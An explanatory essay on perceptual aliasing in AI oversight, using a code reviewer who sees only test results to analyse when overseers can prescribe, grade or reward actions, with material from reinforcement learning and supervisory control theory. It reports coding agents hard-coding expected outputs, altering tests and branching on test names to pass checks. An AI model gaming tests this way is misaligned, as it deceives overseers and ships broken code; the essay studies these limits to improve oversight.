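# When an Overseer Cannot Tell Apart Situations That Need Different Actions

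## What an overseer sees and what it has to judge

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot or a chatbot. An overseer is whoever judges, rewards or restricts the agent, and it may be a person, another model or a short program. Overseers rarely see everything that bears on their verdict. A manager reads a summary of a forty-hour week, and an examiner often sees a student's answer without the working. This is harmless unless two situations that call for different actions look the same to the overseer. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, call this problem perceptual aliasing. Control engineers and statisticians have their own versions of it, and it is now a practical problem for people who train and check AI systems.

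Writers on AI use "oversight" in more than one way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides it into a state (understanding) and an act (exercising control). In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which sets policy or reviews what happened. An overseer in the broad sense may do either. Someone still has to notice a failure before anyone can correct it, and noticing depends on what information reaches the overseer.

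### A reviewer who sees only the test result

Suppose a company lets a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself, fix bugs in its software. After each change to the code, automatic tests run the program on stored inputs and compare its outputs with stored expected outputs. The reviewer sees only whether the tests passed. The next step is to merge the change into the product, reject it, or rerun the tests. In some arrangements the reviewer orders the step, and in others the agent takes it and the reviewer judges it afterwards.

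Four situations can arise. In s1 the agent has fixed the bug, and the right step is to merge. In s2 the agent has hard-coded the expected outputs, so the program returns the stored answers for the stored inputs, but the bug remains for every other input. The tests pass, but the right step is to reject. In s3 the code is wrong and the tests fail. The right step is to reject, though a rerun does no harm because it takes a few minutes and the tests fail again. In s4 the test server was down, so the failure is not evidence about the code. Rejecting could throw away a good fix and merging would let in an untested one, so the right step is to rerun the tests.

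| Situation | What has happened | What the reviewer sees | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | The agent fixed the bug | Tests pass | Merge |
| s2 | The agent hard-coded the expected outputs | Tests pass | Reject |
| s3 | The code is wrong | Tests fail | Reject or rerun |
| s4 | The test server was down | Tests fail | Rerun |

The following notation generalizes the example. Let S be the set of situations, where a situation is everything that determines which actions are correct, including what the overseer does not see. Let Ω be the set of possible observations, which for the reviewer is {pass, fail}. The observation map O: S → Ω gives what the overseer observes in each situation, so O(s1) = O(s2) = pass and O(s3) = O(s4) = fail. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use this notation for people who evaluate AI systems. When observations depend partly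 on chance, a probability P(o | s) of each observation o in each situation s replaces O.

A cell is a set of situations that look the same to the overseer. The reviewer's view has two cells, {s1, s2} and {s3, s4}. Let A be the set of all actions and A*(s) the subset acceptable in situation s. For example, A*(s3) = {reject, rerun}.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory of AI evaluation on nearly the same parts, with a "perception map" in place of O and a set G(s) of acceptable replies in place of A*(s). Mahran states as a lemma that anything an overseer computes from its observations alone comes out the same for every situation in a cell. Even a cleverer reviewer who gets the same one-word report cannot treat s1 differently from s2. Tossing a coin does not help either, because the odds are the same in both situations.

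### How mixed the two cells are in practice

Coding agents sometimes hard-code answers. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and saw OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheat explicitly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists forms of such cheating, including code that branches on the names of test files or on the strings a test expects. Some agents also alter the tests.

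Most changes that pass the tests but should not be merged are probably more ordinary than that. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a review of 296 changes written by AI agents, carried out by four maintainers of three open-source projects. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been merged, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. Their reasons ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the reported problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so the share may well be lower for current agents working with a reviewer. Still, the "pass" cell of a real project contains many situations besides s1 and s2.

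The "fail" cell is mixed too. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) collected build records from 1,960 open-source Java projects (a build is one automatic run of compiling and testing). Excluding reruns caused only by an approval rule, they found that 67.73% of rerun builds changed their outcome with no change to the code. Unreliable tests and network problems, both similar to s4, were among the most common causes. Developers rerun the failures they already suspect, so the figure does not measure how often failures in general are false alarms.

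Other failures are real but unrelated to the change under review, for instance because a colleague's earlier change broke the program. In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) studied seven Apache projects and estimated that developers take a median of about four hours to establish whether their own change caused a failure. They measured the time between the failure notice and a developer's comment, so the estimate includes time not spent investigating, such as meals and sleep.

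The table leaves out the case of overly strict tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can reject a correct fix that takes a different approach, because their authors wrote them to check one specific change. The right action after such a failure is to merge the fix.

### Policies, rewards and training from human feedback

A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, or a probability for each action. A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the total reward over a whole course of events, often with later rewards discounted. The standard model that combines these is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state and a reward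 function. "Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in.

The partially observable version, or POMDP, drops that last assumption. The agent gets an observation that depends on the state, and must infer from its history which state it is probably in. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. The robot should keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each place it might be, and update it after every move.

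In a POMDP the agent has a limited view of the state. In the review example the overseer has the limited view, since the agent may know that it hard-coded the outputs but the overseer cannot see this. Lang and colleagues model this arrangement, with an agent that sees the full state and a human who sees only observations. The difference matters because a reward supplied by the overseer can depend only on what the overseer saw, whereas the reward in the office robot's model depends on where the robot really is, even if the robot is lost.

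Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, is one example. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it in two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a function that turns those preferences into scores. Then the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If the people comparing answers see only test results, and both changes pass, they have no grounds for preferring the change from s1 to the one from s2.

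### Prescribing, grading and rewarding

The reviewer in the example could have any of three jobs. The first is to prescribe the action that should follow each observation. The second is to grade an action a that the agent has already picked, by determining whether a belongs to A*(s). The third is to supply a reward, a number that a training algorithm uses to change what the agent does in future.

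An overseer may see enough to prescribe an action but not enough to judge one. When the tests fail, the reviewer can prescribe a rerun, which is right in both s3 and s4. But if the agent has rejected the change on its own, the reviewer has to judge that choice, which was right in s3 and wrong in s4, and the reviewer can't tell from the failed tests which situation it was.

Reward is harder to place on that scale. It requires more than a mark does, because it has to convey how much better one outcome is than another. But random errors matter less in a reward, because training averages over many trials and they tend to cancel out, while systematic errors remain. A reviewer who gives a reward whenever the tests pass will reward hard-coding as much as a repair, and hard-coding may well be less work. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, measures the result as the gap between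 an agent's pass rate on visible tests and its pass rate on held-out tests.

The same act can also grade an answer and provide training data. Lang and colleagues mention the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who click them are usually grading an answer without having seen the web pages the model consulted, and OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on those clicks.

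### Missing, noisy or not understood

An overseer may not know the full situation because evidence never arrives, because random errors corrupt the evidence on the way, or because the overseer cannot interpret the evidence it receives. These problems need different fixes, and people often choose the wrong one.

The simplest case is missing evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied language models that judge the output of other language models. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not establish the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When also given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

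Paying for a better judge did not make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold, on a set of claims to check against source documents. On a score where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the documents reached 0.587, and the worst judge with them reached 0.775. They caution that three similar scores do not prove that no judge could do better without the documents, and a judge can catch some errors from general knowledge alone. For the code reviewer, the missing evidence is the code itself. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, while extra held-back tests improved detection very little.

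Noisy evidence is a different problem, and repetition helps with it. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) describes tests that both pass and fail on the same version of the code, and identifies repeated runs as the usual remedy. Practitioners at the software company SAP report using 500 hours of computing a day on these reruns for one branch of one product. Of the 35,634 unreliable builds that Ge and Zhang identified, 10,406 needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed.

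People's judgments are also noisy. When METR gave maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them.

But rerunning doesn't help in s2, because hard-coded answers pass every time. Whether it helps in s4 depends on how long the server stays down. A rerun gives the reviewer a fresh result if the server comes back within the hour, but if it stays down for a week, further reruns add nothing and somebody has to look at the server.

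The remaining case is evidence that the overseer has but does not understand. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Some tasks contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They resolved 28 of 71 planted defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

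Misunderstanding explains only part of that. Some participants could have collected the evidence they needed but never ran a test that could have exposed the defect. Others had the evidence on the screen and misread it. Skill also made a difference, with beginners resolving 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1%. Those percentages are rough because one group had six people and the other seven, but everyone had access to the same code, so a lack of access cannot explain the gap.

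Manheim and Homewood make a practical distinction between reviewers who miss a failure because they are fallible and reviewers who miss it because they lack the understanding to find it. They argue that further review helps only in the first case. That seems slightly too strong, since a second reviewer may know more than the first. The claim does hold when nobody available knows enough, which is a real concern when agents are more capable than the people who check them. Cells depend on what the overseer can tell apart, not on what the screen shows. If a reviewer cannot read Python, s1 and s2 still share a cell even when the reviewer has the full code.

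## Look-alike situations that need different actions

A robot that can only see forward may have a battery charger behind it. The robot should back up if the charger is there and do something else if it isn't, but the camera image is the same either way. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) uses this example to explain perceptual aliasing, in which situations that look identical at a given moment require different responses.

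Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, had used the term more broadly. They studied programs that choose which part of a scene to look at, so one internal description could stand for several states of the world, and one state could have several descriptions. They called either kind of overlap perceptual aliasing and thought it could help as well as harm, because a program benefits from ignoring differences that don't matter to its task. Chrisman's narrower definition covers only the harmful cases, including the code reviewer's "pass" cell.

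In both papers the limited view belongs to the agent and not to an overseer, and this changes what goes wrong.

### Tests for prescribing and for grading

An overseer who knows only the observation has to follow a rule that gives one action for each observation. Let c be the cell of situations that produce observation o. The action that the rule gives for o is right throughout the cell only if it belongs to A\*(s), the set of acceptable actions, for every s in c. Such an action exists exactly when those sets have a member in common:

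⋂ A\*(s) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all s in c.

The overseer can always prescribe a correct action if every cell meets this condition, and otherwise cannot.

Grading demands more. The grade can depend only on the observation and on the action a that the agent took. Suppose s and s′ share a cell, and a is acceptable in s but not in s′. The overseer gives a the same grade in both situations, so one of the two grades is wrong. To grade every possible action correctly, the overseer needs

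A\*(s) = A\*(s′) for all s and s′ in the same cell.

This is also sufficient, since the overseer can then look up the cell's set and check whether a is in it. If every situation has at least one acceptable action, a cell that meets the grading condition also meets the prescribing condition.

In the review example, the "fail" cell has the sets {reject, rerun} for wrong code (s3) and {rerun} for a server that was down (s4). The cell passes the prescribing test because the sets share an action, but it fails the grading test because they are not equal. The "pass" cell has {merge} for the real fix (s1) and {reject} for the hard-coded one (s2). It fails both tests because these sets have no action in common.

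After a failure, merging is always wrong and rerunning is always right, so the reviewer can grade both. Only a rejection is in doubt. A company could forbid the agent to reject a change on its first failure, though each rerun would take a few minutes. No similar rule works for the "pass" cell, where the two actions in doubt are the two that matter.

When observations depend partly on chance, the same tests apply to the set of all situations that have a nonzero probability of producing o. This standard is strict, because a one-in-a-million glitch is enough to fail it. An overseer who can tolerate occasional mistakes will want to weigh the probabilities instead.

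### Why the agent has no incentive to use what it knows

Even if the agent can tell the two situations apart, the reviewer's reward gives it no reason to act differently in them. Let r(o, a) be the reward for action a after observation o, and assume that the action does not change what the reviewer observes. The reward for action a in situation s is then r(O(s), a). Since O(s1) = O(s2) = pass, the agent faces the same three rewards in both situations: r(pass, merge), r(pass, reject) and r(pass, rerun). The action with the highest reward is therefore the same for a real fix and a hard-coded one.

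The same holds on average. Suppose that 10% of passing changes are hard-coded, and that the agent conscientiously merges the real fixes and rejects the others. Its expected reward is 0.9 r(pass, merge) + 0.1 r(pass, reject). An agent that never looks at the code and rejects a random tenth of passing changes earns exactly as much. To prove this for any policy, let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and average it over the cell:

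π̄(a | o) = Σ P(s | o) π(a | s), summing over the situations s in the cell.

The averaged policy π̄ is the same for every situation in a cell. It has the same expected reward as π because r is constant within each cell. So no policy that uses differences within a cell can get more reward than the best policy that doesn't.

This claim is about incentives and doesn't predict that the agent will behave badly. An agent that already tends to flag hard-coded outputs may keep doing so if merging and rejecting receive the same reward. But if merging receives more, training pushes the agent toward merging in both situations.

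This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's action does not change what the reviewer sees. If the agent can attach a new test that exposes the hard-coded outputs, the assumption fails, and the reviewer can reward the agent for attaching the test. When the agent acts over a longer period, the assumption has to cover later observations too. A hard-coded change may lead to a customer complaint next week, and a reward that takes complaints into account can separate s2 from s1.

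### The cost of one rule for both situations

A reviewer who cannot tell s1 from s2 must still merge or reject each change. Let p be the share of passing changes that are hard-coded, and suppose that rejecting a good fix has a loss of 1 and merging a bad one has a loss of L. The average loss per change is then pL if the reviewer merges everything that passes, and 1 − p if the reviewer rejects it all. When p is 10%, these losses are 0.1L and 0.9.

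| Loss from a wrong merge (L) | Merge every passing change | Reject every passing change | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Merge |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Reject |

The best rule loses 0.5 at L = 5 and 0.9 at L = 20. The two rules lose the same amount when pL = 1 − p, or p = 1/(1 + L). The reviewer should therefore reject passing changes when more than about 4.8% of them are hard-coded at L = 20, or more than about 16.7% at L = 5.

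A reviewer who could see and understand the code would lose nothing, so reading the code is worth at most the loss under the best blind rule. At L = 20, that is up to 0.9 per passing change. Without reading the code, the reviewer's best option is to reject every fix the agent produces, which leaves little reason to have the agent. If half of the passing changes should not be merged, roughly the share in METR's review, the break-even point is L = 1, and a reviewer with only the test result should reject everything once a bad merge does more harm than a lost fix.

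Choosing at random doesn't lower the average loss. If the reviewer merges with probability q, the average loss is qpL + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. Randomizing helps a little when nobody knows p and the reviewer wants to limit the worst-case loss. Merging with probability 1/(1 + L) makes the expected loss L/(1 + L) in both situations. For L = 20 that is about 0.95, compared with a worst-case loss of 1 for always rejecting.

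A similar limit applies to overseers that estimate a quantity, such as how many inputs a program gets wrong. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) study how well a summary of a model's internal state can predict what an intervention will do, in language models built from specialized parts called experts. They call two contexts aliased when both have the same summary. If the true results in two aliased contexts differ by D, then any fixed prediction is off by at least D/2 in one of them. To prove this, let x and y be the true results and f the single prediction for both. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to y, which is D, is at most the distance from x to f plus the distance from f to y, so at least one of those two distances is D/2 or more.

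Suppose a real fix leaves no wrong outputs and a hard-coded one leaves 40. A reviewer who sees only that the tests passed must give the same estimate for both, so the estimate will be wrong by at least 20 for one of them. The average error can be much smaller. Wang and colleagues also prove that the smallest possible average squared error equals the variance of the true result given the summary. If 10% of passing changes are hard-coded, the estimate that minimizes this error is 4 wrong outputs, and the average squared error is 144, or a typical error of 12. If only 1% are hard-coded, the typical error drops to about 4, but the worst-case error is still at least 20. Whether rare look-alikes matter therefore depends on how much harm a single bad case can do, which the average error doesn't show.

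### Harmless merging, and merging that misleads a learner

Most of what an overseer fails to see makes no difference. The reviewer can treat two repaired programs alike even if one has longer variable names. Researchers in reinforcement learning deliberately merge states because a learner with fewer states usually learns faster. They call this state abstraction and have proposed several rules for when it is safe. Jong and Stone suggested in 2005 that a program may ignore a feature if the states merged by ignoring it have the same optimal action. This rule closely resembles the prescribing test.

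Requiring only that look-alike situations share a correct action is too weak for some learning methods. Whitehead and Ballard show this with a row of positions numbered 0 to 6, followed by a goal worth 5,000. The agent can move left or right, and moving right is always correct. Each extra step from the goal multiplies a position's value by 0.8, so position 5 is worth 4,000 and position 2 is worth 2,048. If positions 2 and 5 look the same to the agent, an overseer with the same view could still prescribe and grade actions perfectly, because moving right is correct in both.

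The agent learns by one-step Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the return for each action after each observation. After every move, it shifts that estimate toward a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the position it reached. Positions 2 and 5 share one estimate, V. The agent passes through each of them once on the way to the goal, so V settles at the average of their two targets. The target from position 5 is 4,000. Position 4 leads to position 5, so its estimate is 0.8V. Position 3's estimate is 0.64V, which makes the target from position 2 0.512V. Solving V = ½(0.512V + 4,000) gives V ≈ 2,688.

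At position 3 the agent can go right to position 4, with an estimate of about 2,150, or back to position 2, which appears to be worth 2,688, so it turns back. Turning back doesn't help, because the high estimate came from position 5. Once the agent keeps turning back, it seldom reaches position 5, V falls, and going right looks better again. The cycle repeats, and Whitehead and Ballard report that the system never settles on one policy. They call an internal state "consistent" only if the situations behind it share both the best action and its value.

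Walsh, Li and Littman (2006) give the general results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. If the merged states share the best action and its value, Q-learning may fail to converge, but its policy is still optimal. If they share only the best action, Q-learning can converge on a suboptimal policy. In one of their examples, a grid world with coordinates X and Y and two further variables, the best action depends only on X, but planning with X alone gives a poor policy. X and Y together are enough. So a view that is good enough for a person judging actions can still be too coarse for an algorithm that learns values from it.

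Whitehead and Ballard also built a program to cope with the problem. It had to pick up the green block from a pile of four, first removing any blocks on top of it. After each physical action, the program shifted its attention four times to collect several descriptions of the same scene. It then gave most of the credit or blame for its next action to the description with the highest predicted return, which they called the "lion". If the result fell short of the prediction, the program reset that description's value to zero, because the description might mix up different states. Over time the program learned to keep its attention on the green block, since the height of the stack above it shows how much work is left. It failed almost every trial at the start and fewer than 5% after 1,000 trials.

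This worked because the program controlled where it looked and some available view always distinguished the states that mattered. In a harder version with up to 20 extra blocks, some stacks were too tall for the program to measure from any angle, but its success rate fell only slightly. A reviewer who is allowed to open the code is in a similar position to the program, unlike one who receives a single word and has nothing else to check.

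### Telling aliasing from noise

The lion rule depends on the same action in the same state always having the same result. If a stack occasionally topples by accident, a good description will sometimes predict a better result than the program gets, and the program will discard it. Whitehead and Ballard warn that one such accident can ruin an otherwise perfect policy. They suggest tolerating small or occasional shortfalls, though they had not tested this.

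Noise and aliasing are easy to confuse because both produce variable results after the same observation. Wang and colleagues give the same caution about their variance formula, which adds the information lost in the summary to the randomness of the outcome.

Reruns, the usual remedy for unreliable tests, can also distinguish noise from aliasing. Suppose that wrong code always fails its tests, while good code with an unreliable test fails half the time, independently on each run. One failure is weak evidence that the code is wrong. But good code would fail five times in a row only once in 32 attempts, so a few reruns will almost always distinguish the two. If instead P(o | s) = P(o | s′) for every observation o, as with s1 and s2 on the stored tests, both situations produce the same results in the same proportions, and no number of reruns can distinguish them.

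### When earlier observations separate the situations

A robot that has just driven past its charger can use memory to determine that the charger is behind it. Chrisman gave the learner a predictive model that tracks the parts of the world the learner cannot currently see. The model is probabilistic, to allow for noisy sensors and uncertain actions, and the learner has to build it from experience. The block-moving program had no memory, which Whitehead and Ballard name as a limitation. They give the example of a bus driver who hears the exit bell and has to remember it until the next stop.

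Memory can help an agent tell apart some situations that look alike, because the agent can use a longer record instead of only the latest observation. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) gives a precise condition under which a record of fixed length is enough. A partially observable decision process is "m-step decodable" if the last m observations, together with the actions between them, determine the current state. When m is 1, the current observation determines the state, so the agent needs no memory. For larger m, a policy that uses only the last m steps can do as well as one that sees the state.

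Memory can sometimes help the reviewer. If the tests for three unrelated changes all failed in the past ten minutes, the latest failure probably belongs to s4 rather than s3. But memory can't distinguish the real fix from the hard-coded one if both failed the tests before the agent's last edit and passed after it. Their records are identical, and longer records of the same kind will be too. Control theorists have studied in detail what a supervisor can enforce when whole histories look alike.

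Evidence may also arrive later. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) defines "weakly revealing" processes, in which observations carry at least some information about every hidden difference. Any two groups of states with no state in common must give different probabilities of observations, whatever the probabilities of the states within each group. Equivalently, the table of probabilities P(o | s), with one column per state, must have linearly independent columns. The table's smallest singular value must also be at least a positive margin α, so that the differences are large enough to detect.

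With a single observation, this condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states. The reviewer has two possible observations and four situations, so the condition fails. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the next m observations and the actions between them. If customers complain about broken programs within a month, future observations can separate s1 from s2. But no value of m is large enough if the only future observations are more runs of the same tests.

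One condition concerns past observations and the other concerns future ones, and only past observations can help with the decision at hand. A complaint next month comes too late for today's merge, though it can help a learner find a better policy over many merges. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed m, an agent in a weakly revealing process can learn a nearly optimal policy from a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the number of states and observations and with 1/α. The computing time may still be impractical.

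Without any such condition, learning can take a very large number of trials. In the example, the agent has to enter the right sequence of actions, like the combination of a lock, and sees nothing informative until the last step. If it chooses among 4 actions at each of 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million, and it can only find the right one by trying them.

A learner may also be unable to discover that memory matters. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. Lateness may or may not carry over into the next period. The planner's records fit both possibilities equally well, however many years they cover, because nobody ever sends a shipment on the route just after a late one. Murjani and Patel prove the general point with a small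 maze in which a cue at the start may or may not predict what lies at the end of a corridor. An agent that always waits at the start never learns whether it does, even though the agent visits every state of the model in which the cue matters. One run down the corridor could settle the question. A separate theory covers the wider problem of learning when outcomes stay hidden.

### When a coin toss beats a fixed rule

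An agent without memory can sometimes do better by acting at random. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves this with two states that look the same to the agent. In the first state, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while action B gives −R and leaves it there. In the second state, the roles of A and B are reversed. An agent that always picks the same action therefore gets R at most once and −R on every other step. The table gives the totals for R = 1 when each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

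| Policy | Total discounted payoff |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and picks the right action | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | At least 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always picks the same action | At most −8 |

All of these gaps grow without limit as R increases, so the loss from failing to tell apart just two states can be arbitrarily large. Flipping a coin is far better than always taking the same action, but still far worse than seeing the state. Alternating does better than the coin but requires a small amount of memory, because the agent has to remember which action comes next.

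Tossing a coin did not reduce the average loss on a single merge decision, where the reviewer's choice has no effect on which situation comes next. It does help in the two-state example. There, a fixed rule leads the agent into the state where that rule is wrong and keeps it there, while a coin toss lets the agent leave.

Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, say that methods that use memory to estimate the hidden state are notorious for needing a lot of computation, which is one reason to study policies that use no memory and choose actions partly at random. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice, but that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case.

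The reviewer faces a milder version of the same trap after a failed test. The rule "rerun after every failure" passes the prescribing test, but if the code is wrong, a reviewer with no memory keeps rerunning the tests forever. Rejecting at random after a quarter of all failures would end this after four failed runs on average, but would also reject a quarter of the changes that failed only because the server was briefly down. A reviewer who counts failures can do better by rerunning once and rejecting on the second failure. This rejects the bad code and keeps the good fix, provided that the server is back by then.

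## Supervising a sequence of events seen only in part

Some overseers watch a process and can intervene only by forbidding certain next steps. Control engineers call this supervisory control. They call the process the plant and the overseer the supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham founded the theory and survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. It covers systems that change through sudden events at irregular times, such as computer operating systems.

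Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, define a supervisor as a rule that gives, for each sequence of observed events, the set of events allowed next. The supervisor does not choose which of these events happens. An event is observable if the supervisor sees it happen and controllable if the supervisor can forbid it. Some events are only one of these, as in the example of a water tank with a valve at the bottom in Su (2016), *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?* The supervisor can forbid the valve to open or close but gets no signal when it moves. It sees the water reach each level but cannot forbid the water to rise.

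The code review example becomes a plant with four events: edit, hard-code, pass and merge. In this simplified version, the agent edits the program once, may then hard-code the expected outputs, and always passes the tests. The supervisor sees every event except the hard-coding. It can prevent edits and merges, but it cannot prevent the tests from passing or, for now, the agent from hard-coding.

### Which rules a supervisor can enforce

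A history is the sequence of events so far. Let L(G) be the set of histories that the plant G can produce. The supervisor's view O(u) of a history u is u with the hidden events deleted, so "edit, hard-code, pass" looks the same as "edit, pass". A specification K is the set of completed histories that the rules permit, and K̄ contains those histories and all their beginnings.

Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, trace the central condition to two papers from 1988, one by Cieslak and colleagues and the other Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems*. The condition is called observability. If two permitted histories look alike and the rules allow an event after one of them, they may not forbid it after the other. In symbols, for all u and v in K̄ with O(u) = O(v), and every controllable event σ:

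if uσ ∈ K̄ and vσ ∈ L(G), then vσ ∈ K̄.

The condition applies only if vσ is in L(G), that is, only if σ can happen after v. Apart from this restriction, it resembles the earlier test for grading, which required look-alike situations to have the same acceptable actions.

Schmidt, in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, states the main theorem. A supervisor can make the plant produce exactly the behaviour in K, without ever leaving it unable to complete a history, if and only if K meets three conditions:

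- K is controllable: if u ∈ K̄, σ is uncontrollable and uσ ∈ L(G), then uσ ∈ K̄.
- K is observable.
- K is closed relative to the plant: K = K̄ ∩ Lₘ(G), where Lₘ(G) is the set of histories that the plant counts as complete.

Controllability is needed because the supervisor cannot stop an uncontrollable event from breaking the rules. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that releases software. Once a release starts, it finishes by itself, but an incident may freeze all releases before then. The supervisor cannot prevent the incident or stop the release from finishing, so it can avoid publishing during a freeze only by never letting a release start. Gu and Zhu solve this by adding a separate publishing step, which the supervisor can refuse.

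Without observability, the supervisor would have to both allow and forbid the same event after the same observation. The closure condition is needed because a supervisor that only forbids events cannot change which histories count as complete. Suppose a change is marked complete in the plant when its tests pass, and again after it is merged, but the specification accepts only merged changes as complete. No supervisor can enforce this, because every merged change passes the tests first.

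When all three conditions hold, the supervisor can follow a simple rule. After each observation, it allows every uncontrollable event, and it allows any other event if at least one permitted history that fits the observation continues with that event.

Now suppose the company's rule is that the agent may hard-code or merge but not do both, and that every history counts as complete. The rule is controllable, because the only event that breaks it is a merge. But it isn't observable. The histories u = "edit, pass" and v = "edit, hard-code, pass" look the same to the overseer, yet the rule allows a merge after u and forbids one after v, where a merge is also possible.

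### Preventing an event that the supervisor cannot see

Suppose the company moves the expected outputs to a server the agent cannot read. Hard-coding is now controllable, although still hidden. The supervisor does not have to detect an event to forbid it.

This does not make the old rule enforceable, because that rule still permits both look-alike histories. The company also has to change the rule to "never hard-code". The permitted histories are then the empty one, "edit", "edit, pass" and "edit, pass, merge". No two of these look alike, so the rule is observable. It is also controllable, because only hard-coding could break it, and the supervisor can now forbid that. A reviewer who sees "edit, pass" can safely merge, even though the reviewer sees no more than before.

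Cui and colleagues point out that an observation narrows down the plant's state further under supervision, because the supervisor has prevented some of the histories that could have produced it. *Do What You Know* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2021) gives a similar example with a supervisor that sees no events at all. A test that Ricker and Rudie published in 2007 wrongly implied that no supervisor could enforce the rules in this example, because it required correct decisions even in states that the plant can reach only by breaking the rules. Forbidding one event keeps the plant out of such a state, so the supervisor never has to decide what to do there. Ritsuka and Rudie correct the test by requiring the supervisor to consider only permitted states.

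### The cost of checking a rule and building a supervisor

Schmidt describes a program that checks observability automatically by exploring pairs of permitted histories. A visible event must occur in both histories together, but a hidden event may occur in just one. The program reports a violation if it reaches a point where the rules allow a controllable event in the first history but forbid it in the second, where the plant could also produce it.

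For the "not both" rule, the two histories each start with an edit, the second adds the hard-coding, and both pass. The program then finds that the rule allows a merge only in the first history.

If the specification has |Y| states and the plant has |X|, the program has to examine at most about |Y|²|X| combinations. For a specification with 100 states and a plant with 1,000, that is 10 million, which a computer can check easily.

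Building a supervisor can be much harder, because a common method tracks every set of states the plant might be in after each observation. A plant with |Q| states can have up to 2^|Q| such sets, which is more than a billion for 30 states (*Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems*, 2025).

### Why there may be no best rule

When a supervisor cannot enforce a specification exactly, the natural fallback is to enforce the largest part of it that the supervisor can. If the supervisor saw every event, a largest part would always exist, because combining two controllable rules gives another controllable rule. When some events are hidden, a largest part may not exist, as in the review example once the company can prevent hard-coding.

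| Rule | Longest permitted histories | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never hard-code | edit, pass, merge | Yes |
| Never merge | edit, pass; edit, hard-code, pass | Yes |
| Not both | edit, pass, merge; edit, hard-code, pass | No |

The third rule permits every history that either of the first two permits, and no others. Neither of the first two could permit any more of these histories and still be enforceable. Cai and colleagues call observability "myopic" because each rule is checked only against the histories it permits. The check on "never hard-code" therefore leaves out the hard-coded history, and the check on "never merge" leaves out the merge, but the check on their combination has to include both.

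A company would prefer "never hard-code", since that rule gets it working code. But this preference comes from outside the theory, which compares rules only by the histories they permit. A larger plant may have many such maximal rules.

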